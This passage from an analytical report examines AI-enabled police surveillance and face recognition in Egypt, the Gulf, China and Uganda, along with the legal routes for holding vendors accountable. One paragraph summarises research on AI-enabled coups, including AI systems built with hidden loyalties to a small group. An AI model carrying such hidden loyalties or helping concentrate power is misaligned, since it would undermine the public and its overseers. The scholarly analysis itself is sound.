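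Microsoft's local staff were part of the problem. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after headquarters investigated the subsidiary's work with the ministry. The Decoder reports that one question was whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. Microsoft had opened a channel for anonymous reports in autumn 2025. In its final report, it promised to check contracts with security agencies more carefully before signing and to review how it oversees employees' security clearances in some foreign markets.

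Staff on site improve a vendor's knowledge only if they are free to report what they see. An employee with a security clearance from the customer's government may know exactly what the customer is doing but be legally forbidden to tell headquarters. FLIR's engineer at Falcon Eye in Abu Dhabi could have been in that position.

The Israeli case also depended on intelligence officers who talked to reporters and on two Israeli outlets that could publish the story. Such sources and outlets are hard to find in Egypt or the Gulf. In Egypt, an officer who leaked the same facts would risk prison, as would a journalist who printed them.

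### Rules for language models

Police who want to search video by typing a description may use models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose terms also restrict surveillance. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, and face databases built without people's consent. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bans face recognition, predictive policing and tracking people without their consent, and neither company limits these bans to American police.

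In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms. It kept its rule forbidding customers of its generative AI from tracking or monitoring people without their consent.

These companies can often see more than a storage vendor can, because they monitor what customers type for signs of abuse. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on a social media monitoring tool, which the users claimed sent reports on protests in the West to Chinese security services. That October it reported banning another user, apparently connected to the Chinese government, who had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs.

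The bans cut off access to a writing and coding assistant but did not disable the monitoring tool, which seemed to run on a different model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own servers, and its maker then sees as little of how it is used as a police software vendor sees of how its product is used.

### Suing a supplier in the United States

The most important American attempt to win compensation from a company that built a surveillance system began in 2011, when followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the US company Cisco. They alleged that Cisco had developed technology that allowed Chinese authorities to find and seize them. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". One plaintiff also sued two Cisco executives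 under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991.

A court of appeals allowed the case to go ahead in 2023, but the U.S. Supreme Court ended it on 23 June 2026. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that the 1789 statute gives courts the power to hear cases but does not give anyone a right to sue. In 2004 the justices had left open a small possibility that judges could create such rights for the clearest violations of international law. The majority ruled it out, reasoning that Congress should decide when to create a right to sue and that such lawsuits can always disturb foreign policy, which judges are badly placed to weigh.

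The claim against the executives failed because the torture statute applies to a person who "subjects" someone to torture. The majority took this to mean causing the torture, whereas a person who helps a torturer may be several steps removed. The statute also doesn't mention aiding and abetting, though Congress has included it in other laws. The vote was 6–3 on the older statute and 8–1 on the torture statute, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*.

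The ruling did not decide whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* objects that the ruling prevents any effective examination of such claims under federal law. The majority thought that the political branches or international bodies might provide redress. Congress could pass a law on complicity, but until it does, the majority's answer is mostly theoretical.

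If Egyptian police tortured someone after a match by American software, that person could therefore not sue the vendor under either statute. An ordinary negligence claim in a state court may still be possible. The vendor would argue that the case belonged in Egypt, and the claimant would have to show that the software led the police to them.

WhatsApp sued NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, for using its servers to infect about 1,400 phones. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge cut this to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. WhatsApp won because NSO had interfered with WhatsApp's own service. A face recognition vendor that installs software on a ministry's servers does not interfere with another company's computers, so no company has the same grounds to sue.

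### The French criminal cases

Under French law, companies can be prosecuted for complicity in torture, and victims can join the prosecution. The French company Amesys sold an internet monitoring system called Eagle to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. Reporters found the monitoring centre in Tripoli in 2011, and the International Federation for Human Rights and the French League for Human Rights filed a criminal complaint that year. Some of Amesys's managers went on to run Nexa Technologies, which sold a similar system, Cerebro, to Egypt in 2014. The two groups filed a complaint about that sale in 2017.

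In June 2021 investigating judges placed Amesys and four managers from Amesys and Nexa under formal investigation, and they later added Nexa itself. This step requires serious or consistent evidence of involvement. In 2022 an appeal court reportedly set it aside for Nexa and its managers but upheld it for Amesys. Neither case is known to have led to a conviction, 15 years after the first complaint.

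Evidence was easier to obtain in Libya than in Egypt. Libyan witnesses said that interrogators had confronted them with their own intercepted messages, which ties the product to particular victims, and reporters could enter the monitoring centre after Gaddafi fell. In Egypt, the state that bought the system is still in power and controls the files. A case over face recognition would be even harder to prove, since an interrogator does not need to show a detainee the match that led to the arrest.

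Criminal cases can deter suppliers even without a verdict, because managers under investigation face years of legal costs and awkward questions from banks and customers. This would deter a French company more than an Emirati one.

### What is left of the EU's due diligence law

The EU adopted a law in 2024, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, that makes large companies look for human rights abuses linked to their business and act on them. Early in 2026, before the duties had begun to apply, the EU cut it back:

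| | As adopted in 2024 | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Foreign companies covered | €450 million turnover in the EU | €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Victims' right to compensation | A common EU rule | Left to each member state's law |
| Largest fines | Upper limit of at least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover | Upper limit of 3 per cent |
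| Duties begin | In stages from 2027 | July 2029 |

Small specialists such as the German face recognition company Cognitec fall well below either threshold. Huawei probably earns enough in Europe to be covered.

Even for a large vendor, the directive barely covers police use. It applies to a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". On the customer's side, that chain includes only partners who distribute, transport or store a product for the company. A ministry that buys a camera system and uses it is a customer, so the directive does not cover its conduct. The original law had this gap before the cuts.

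The directive also excludes the distribution, transport and storage of products under EU export controls once a government has authorised the export. The rationale is that the licensing authority has already considered the risks, so it would be wasteful for the company to repeat the work. That is sensible if the authority keeps monitoring after the sale, but the licence is decided once, and police may use the system for 15 years. Once the export of a phone-hacking tool is licensed, the directive does not require the vendor to check on later distribution. The exclusion does not apply to ordinary face recognition, which usually needs no licence, but the directive does not cover the customer's use anyway.

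A vendor that does more than sell its tools would have a harder time avoiding the directive. If its engineers ran searches in a ministry's command centre, or its staff decided which alerts to pass to officers, that work would arguably be part of the company's own operations. The law would then require the company to look for harm caused by that work and try to stop it. A vendor could avoid the duty by training the ministry's officers to run the searches themselves, and it would then know less about what they searched for.

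## Effects on protest, crime and the power of the state

Licensing officials and vendors have mostly not kept these systems out of Egypt and the Gulf, so it matters how police use of them affects protest. This effect is hard to measure because arrest records do not include people who stay home out of fear. A fall in arrests could mean that police find fewer protesters, that fewer people dare to protest or that people have less to protest about. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), an MIT economist similarly said that autocracies may come to look less violent because their technology helps them prevent unrest before it starts.

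Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing places in the same country that acquired the technology at different times. The best studies of this kind come from China, where local governments have published records of many of their purchases.

### Face recognition and unrest in Chinese prefectures

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines two sets of records. The first is 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. Only about a quarter of these incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as threats to boycott something. The second is the contracts that police and other security bodies signed with any of 7,837 face recognition companies, drawn from almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In one of these contracts, a police department in Heilongjiang ordered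 a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

A simple comparison of prefectures, the administrative level below the province, could make the software look useless or even harmful because police tend to buy more of it where there has been more unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

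The economists avoided this problem by using the weather, which police purchases cannot influence. Weather affects how willing people are to gather and how easily police can deploy, and it can cause hardship that people protest about. The economists gave a statistical program 18 daily weather measurements for each prefecture and data on whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day. The program selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest, such as thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere. They could then compare prefectures where conditions were equally favourable to unrest but the police had bought different amounts of face recognition.

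In an average prefecture, a rise of one standard deviation in conditions favourable to unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where past police purchases of the software were one standard deviation above average, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was at least half where police had bought more of both the software and high-resolution cameras, while cameras alone made no measurable difference.

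The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. The purchases were also not random, so police who bought more software may have done other things to prevent protest, such as recruiting informants. But AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably does not just reflect well-run local governments. Past unrest did not explain the result either, and it held when the economists accounted for police recruitment.

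Censorship could also distort the result. If censors became stricter in places that bought the software, reported unrest would fall there even if actual unrest did not. But the economists found similar effects for protests and for milder incidents, which censors have less reason to hide.

The study identified face recognition contracts by the company that won them. Hikvision is one of those companies, so an order for its ordinary cameras could have counted as face recognition. Such mistakes would probably make the software look less effective than it was.

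The purchases also helped the vendors. Two years after a company won its first police contract following unrest, it had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in Chinese cities may therefore have helped pay for products that police elsewhere can now buy.

The figure of a quarter is not a sound estimate for Egypt or the Gulf. The study measured mostly small, local incidents, whereas an Egyptian president has more reason to fear another uprising like that of 2011. Protest is also already rare in Egypt and most of the Gulf because participants risk prison or deportation, so the software has less unrest to prevent. Even for China, the economists do not claim that stability rests mainly on AI.

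The finding about cameras is probably more useful. The evidence that Egypt has large camera networks is strong, but the evidence that its police search live video for faces is much weaker. If cameras without face recognition software do little to prevent protest, the software in the Interior Ministry's command centre matters more than the number of cameras on the street. The Chinese contracts date from 2019 or earlier, and face recognition has improved a great deal since then.

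### Surveillance and arrests

*AI-tocracy* leaves open how the software reduces unrest, but *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) offers an explanation. A dictator can prevent protest by arresting determined opponents or by spending money on things that benefit everyone, such as welfare. Arrests are cheaper, but only if the police know whom to arrest, and people who fear the state hide their opinions. Public spending will not win over determined opponents, but it can keep more moderate people from joining them. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, Xu therefore expects the government to make more arrests and spend less on public benefits.

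Xu studied China's Golden Shield Project, which began in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases with internet monitoring and identity checks at hotels, stations and airports. A local official told Xu that when someone on a police list booked a ticket to Beijing to complain about their local government, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The government later added street cameras, starting with pilot projects in 660 counties and city districts.

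Because counties received the system at different times, Xu could compare how they changed. He used two statistical methods, and the true effect should lie between their results if the assumptions behind either one are right.

| Change in counties that received the system | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Local security spending, first phase | 11.6% | 3.6% |
| Political prisoners per county each year, street cameras | 0.095 | 0.084 |
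| The same without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang | 0.109 | 0.042 |

An average county detained 0.13 political prisoners a year, so an increase of 0.095 is large in relative terms, but it amounts to about one extra prisoner per county every ten years. The data come from a US congressional commission's list of known cases, which probably omits many others. By 2017 the difference between counties with and without pilot projects had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the cameras, but he could not test either idea.

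Xu also found that welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system, as his theory predicts. I would not rely on some of his other evidence for this part of the theory.

 

In counties with the street cameras, farmers harvested about 12 per cent less cotton and 5 per cent less grain, which Xu treats as a sign that the government was supporting farming less. Many of the pilot counties were turning from farmland into towns, which is a more likely cause of the smaller harvests than the cameras and could have affected other figures too.

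Xu limits his theory to dictatorships that do not live off natural resources. Gulf governments with large oil and gas revenues can afford both surveillance and generous benefits for citizens, and they can deport foreign residents instead of winning them over. Egypt fits the theory better, but testing the theory there would be hard. For example, the government quadrupled the price of subsidised bread in 2024, but it was short of money and under pressure from its lenders, so better surveillance may have played no part.

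### Studies of imported systems

Most countries import their systems, and researchers know less about the effects in those countries. The best data are on trade. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that when autocracies and weak democracies imported Chinese face recognition during unrest, their political institutions tended to weaken at the same time. The paper found no such decline in the electoral institutions of mature democracies that imported the technology. As with the link between unrest and purchases, this does not show that the software caused the decline.

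In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network published a study of 11 African governments, including those of Egypt and Algeria. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* reports that these governments had spent more than two billion dollars on AI-enabled city surveillance. According to the South China Morning Post, the researchers found that governments often used systems sold for public safety against opponents and activists, and warned that this discourages protest. The effect on protest is harder to establish than the spending, because nobody knows how many people would have protested without the cameras.

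Morocco is a useful comparison because it is also an Arab monarchy, and its data protection law does not cover data collected for state security. *Morocco's Governance of Cities and Borders* (2024) found that Casablanca installed 710 cameras between 2015 and 2017, and that a tender connected with its plans for 577 more failed in early 2022. The study could not establish whether the police used AI against protests. Nobody interviewed for it knew first-hand how the police used the technology, and companies refused to talk because they did not want to lose future police contracts. The police still sent large numbers of officers to demonstrations and relied on informants such as car guards and shopkeepers.

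Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, doubt that surveillance works as well as its buyers hope. They point out that the China Dissent Monitor, which tracks protests, has recorded a continuing rise in dissent, and that protests against pandemic lockdowns spread across the country in 2022 despite the cameras. This is compatible with the findings of *AI-tocracy*, because face recognition could prevent a quarter of the unrest in some places while unpaid wages and land seizures caused more unrest everywhere.

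Carrozza and colleagues expect imported systems to matter most in countries that are still becoming autocratic. China built its cameras on top of a network of neighbourhood committees and local officials, but a government without such a network can buy foreign systems as a partial substitute. By that reasoning, cameras should change less in Egypt or Saudi Arabia, where the security services were already strong, than in Kuwait, which had an elected parliament until 2024.

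### Uganda in November 2020

Ugandan police confirmed that they had used face recognition after protests in November 2020. On 18 November, police arrested Robert Kyagulanyi, a presidential candidate better known as the singer Bobi Wine, for allegedly breaking pandemic rules. Protests broke out in the capital, Kampala, and elsewhere, and lasted two days. Security forces used tear gas and live bullets, and at least 54 people died, by the government's count. Human Rights Watch's *One Year Later, No Justice for Victims of Uganda’s Lethal Clampdown* (2021) says that the dead included bystanders and market traders who had taken no part.

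Within days, the police had arrested 836 people and charged 362 of them, and 330 were in custody awaiting trial, according to New Vision's *Over 800 held as police intensifies hunt for rioters*. The police spokesman, Fred Enanga, said detectives were using public and private cameras, number plate readers and face recognition to identify protesters and looters.

Huawei supplied the cameras. The police confirmed that the cameras had helped them find some of the 836, according to *Uganda is using Huawei's facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020), a news report in the AI Incident Database. The government had paid at least $126 million for the system. According to President Yoweri Museveni, it had 83 monitoring centres, 522 operators and 50 commanders.

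The police did not say how many of the 836 were found by face recognition, traced through number plates or caught on the spot. They also did not say how many matches were false. More than half of those arrested had not yet been charged, but the police may have charged some later. The case therefore shows that police used face recognition to look for people after a political protest, but not that it made much difference to the number of arrests.

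The same cameras could have helped identify the officers who fired. When reporters asked whether any of those officers had been arrested, Enanga instead listed the situations in which police may shoot. A year later, the authorities had not published the results of any investigation or held anyone accountable. The police decided whose faces to search for, and no independent body could make them search for their own officers.

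Ugandan security forces continue to use older methods. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026) reports that soldiers were still seizing government critics and holding them incommunicado in July 2026.

### Evidence on crime

Governments mostly justify these systems as a way to fight crime, and research on ordinary cameras provides a good baseline for judging that claim. A 2019 review of 40 years of research, by the criminologists Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh, David Farrington and Amanda Thomas, combined 76 evaluations that compared areas with cameras to similar areas without them. Crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras relative to those without. The cameras worked best in car parks and had a clear effect on vehicle and property crime, but no clear effect on violent crime. They also worked better when someone was actively watching the video, and when the police combined them with other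 measures such as better lighting.

Most of those evaluations came from Britain and North America. Gulf cities already had little crime for cameras to prevent, so the effect in Dubai could be smaller. Nobody outside the police can check, because Gulf police forces have not published crime figures for matched areas with and without cameras.

There is much less evidence on face recognition. Thaddeus Johnson, Natasha Johnson and colleagues compared 268 cities between 1997 and 2020 in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024). Murder and serious violence fell in cities where the police adopted face recognition, relative to the others, and racial gaps in arrests for violent crime did not widen. Some of the same researchers had found two years earlier that police forces using the software had wider racial gaps in arrests overall.

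The result on violence is plausible, since detectives often have a picture of a suspect but no name. But police departments that buy face recognition may also buy other technology or hire more detectives around the same time, and the researchers could only partly control for that. American police mainly used retrospective searches in those years, so the study provides little evidence about live cameras.

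London's police have published more about live face recognition than most forces, but they mainly count arrests, such as the 173 in Croydon. An arrest can prevent further crimes, or it can happen a month earlier than it would have without the cameras. The police could measure the effect on crime by randomly choosing which of several similar high streets get the cameras each week and comparing crime in all of them. Police in Egypt and the Gulf could run the same trial at little cost because they already have the cameras.

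### How many people repression needs

A government that wants to suppress opposition has always needed people to do it, and those people can refuse, leak documents or change sides. On 31 January 2011 Egypt's army announced that it would not use force against the protesters in Cairo, and President Mubarak resigned 11 days later. Rulers have long tried to reduce this risk. Bahrain, for example, has recruited many of its police officers from Pakistan and other countries, so they have fewer ties to the people they may have to arrest.

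Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove much of this obstacle. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize or keep power without persuading many people to cooperate. They describe three ways this might happen. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear neutral, or a few people could have sole access to the most powerful systems. Their main concern is AI much more capable than police software, and they worry about democracies as well as autocracies.

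Surveillance already takes fewer people than it used to. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people, or about one for every 180. At that ratio Egypt would need around 600,000, but the room in its Security Operations Center seats 76. The comparison overstates what the software can do, since a Stasi informant could report what someone had said at dinner, while a camera mostly records who was where. But a few dozen officers with good software may now be enough to find out who attended a demonstration.

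Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought face recognition, and gave a larger share of the new recruits desk jobs. Xu found that security spending rose with surveillance. The studies cover different years and systems, but both results could hold if governments spend more on repression while relying on fewer people.

Fewer staff probably also means fewer leaks, although each remaining person may be able to copy more. An administrator could copy an entire national face database, far more than a clerk could smuggle out of a paper archive.

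Protesters also benefit from technology, since they can use phones to organise and to film the police. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2023) built a mathematical model in which technology helps both opposition groups and a government that tries to stop them before they act, and concluded that technological progress may strengthen authoritarian control on balance. The model shows that this outcome is possible but does not estimate how often it occurs.

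### Why automation may not be enough

Software can find a protester, but an officer still has to make the arrest. Dubai's police robot alerts the operations room, and officers decide what to do. In Xinjiang, the platform's lists led to detentions only because thousands of officials acted on them. Officers can refuse to make an arrest as long as the software cannot make it without them.

Police and soldiers may have less reason to refuse orders when they are sent to arrest one person than when they face a crowd. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may see neighbours in it and know that the whole country is watching. An officer sent to collect one person from a flat at night has a much easier choice, and may not know why the person is on the list. Xu argues that surveillance lets rulers act before a protest forms, so they depend less on the army and on open violence. Better software therefore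 reduces the risk that security forces will disobey, even if humans still make every arrest.

False alerts are a more practical obstacle, since officers who chase them have less time for real targets. This problem is shrinking quickly, because algorithms make fewer mistakes every year and a complete identity database lets the police discard many false matches automatically. Software that predicts who will become a dissident does not improve in the same way. Engineers can train face recognition on millions of examples where the correct match is known, but very few people ever organise a revolt, and the police cannot know what the people they detained beforehand would have done. A ruler with accurate face recognition may therefore still detain the wrong people, and may accept those errors as long as the detentions keep everyone else afraid.

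Fear also makes it harder for rulers to know what people think. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI may make this worse, because it learns from data distorted by censorship and fear and then confirms what the ruler believes. Officials in Xinjiang who filled in harmless answers to get through their checks produced this kind of data. More accurate face recognition does not help, since it identifies people without revealing their opinions. Software that analyses private messages and purchases might reveal more, until people learn to be careful about what they write and buy.

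How much people hide may depend on how visible the surveillance is. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment with more than 500 Chinese students in which both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance did less damage to trust between people and to the regime's legitimacy. Carrozza and colleagues think digital surveillance can still erode trust in the state over time. If they are right, rulers may need more surveillance to deal with discontent that surveillance helped cause.

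Rivalry between security agencies may also keep the police from searching all the data the state holds, because agencies that distrust each other share data reluctantly. Many rulers keep several forces so that no single commander can overthrow them. Saudi Arabia has a National Guard with its own ministry, separate from the army, and Egypt has police, military and general intelligence services.

Connecting the databases is technically easy, and several services already share one platform at Egypt's Security Operations Center. Whoever runs such a platform could also follow ministers and generals, so a cautious ruler has a reason to keep some of the data apart. How far the databases are connected therefore depends more on how safe the ruler feels than on the quality of the software.

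Foreign suppliers can still withhold updates, spare parts or cloud services, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military unit and Sandvine did when it agreed to leave Egypt. That leverage shrinks as governments find local or Chinese alternatives and run the software on their own servers. Suppliers will probably keep it longer over language models that analyse a whole city's video than over face search, which does not need advanced chips.
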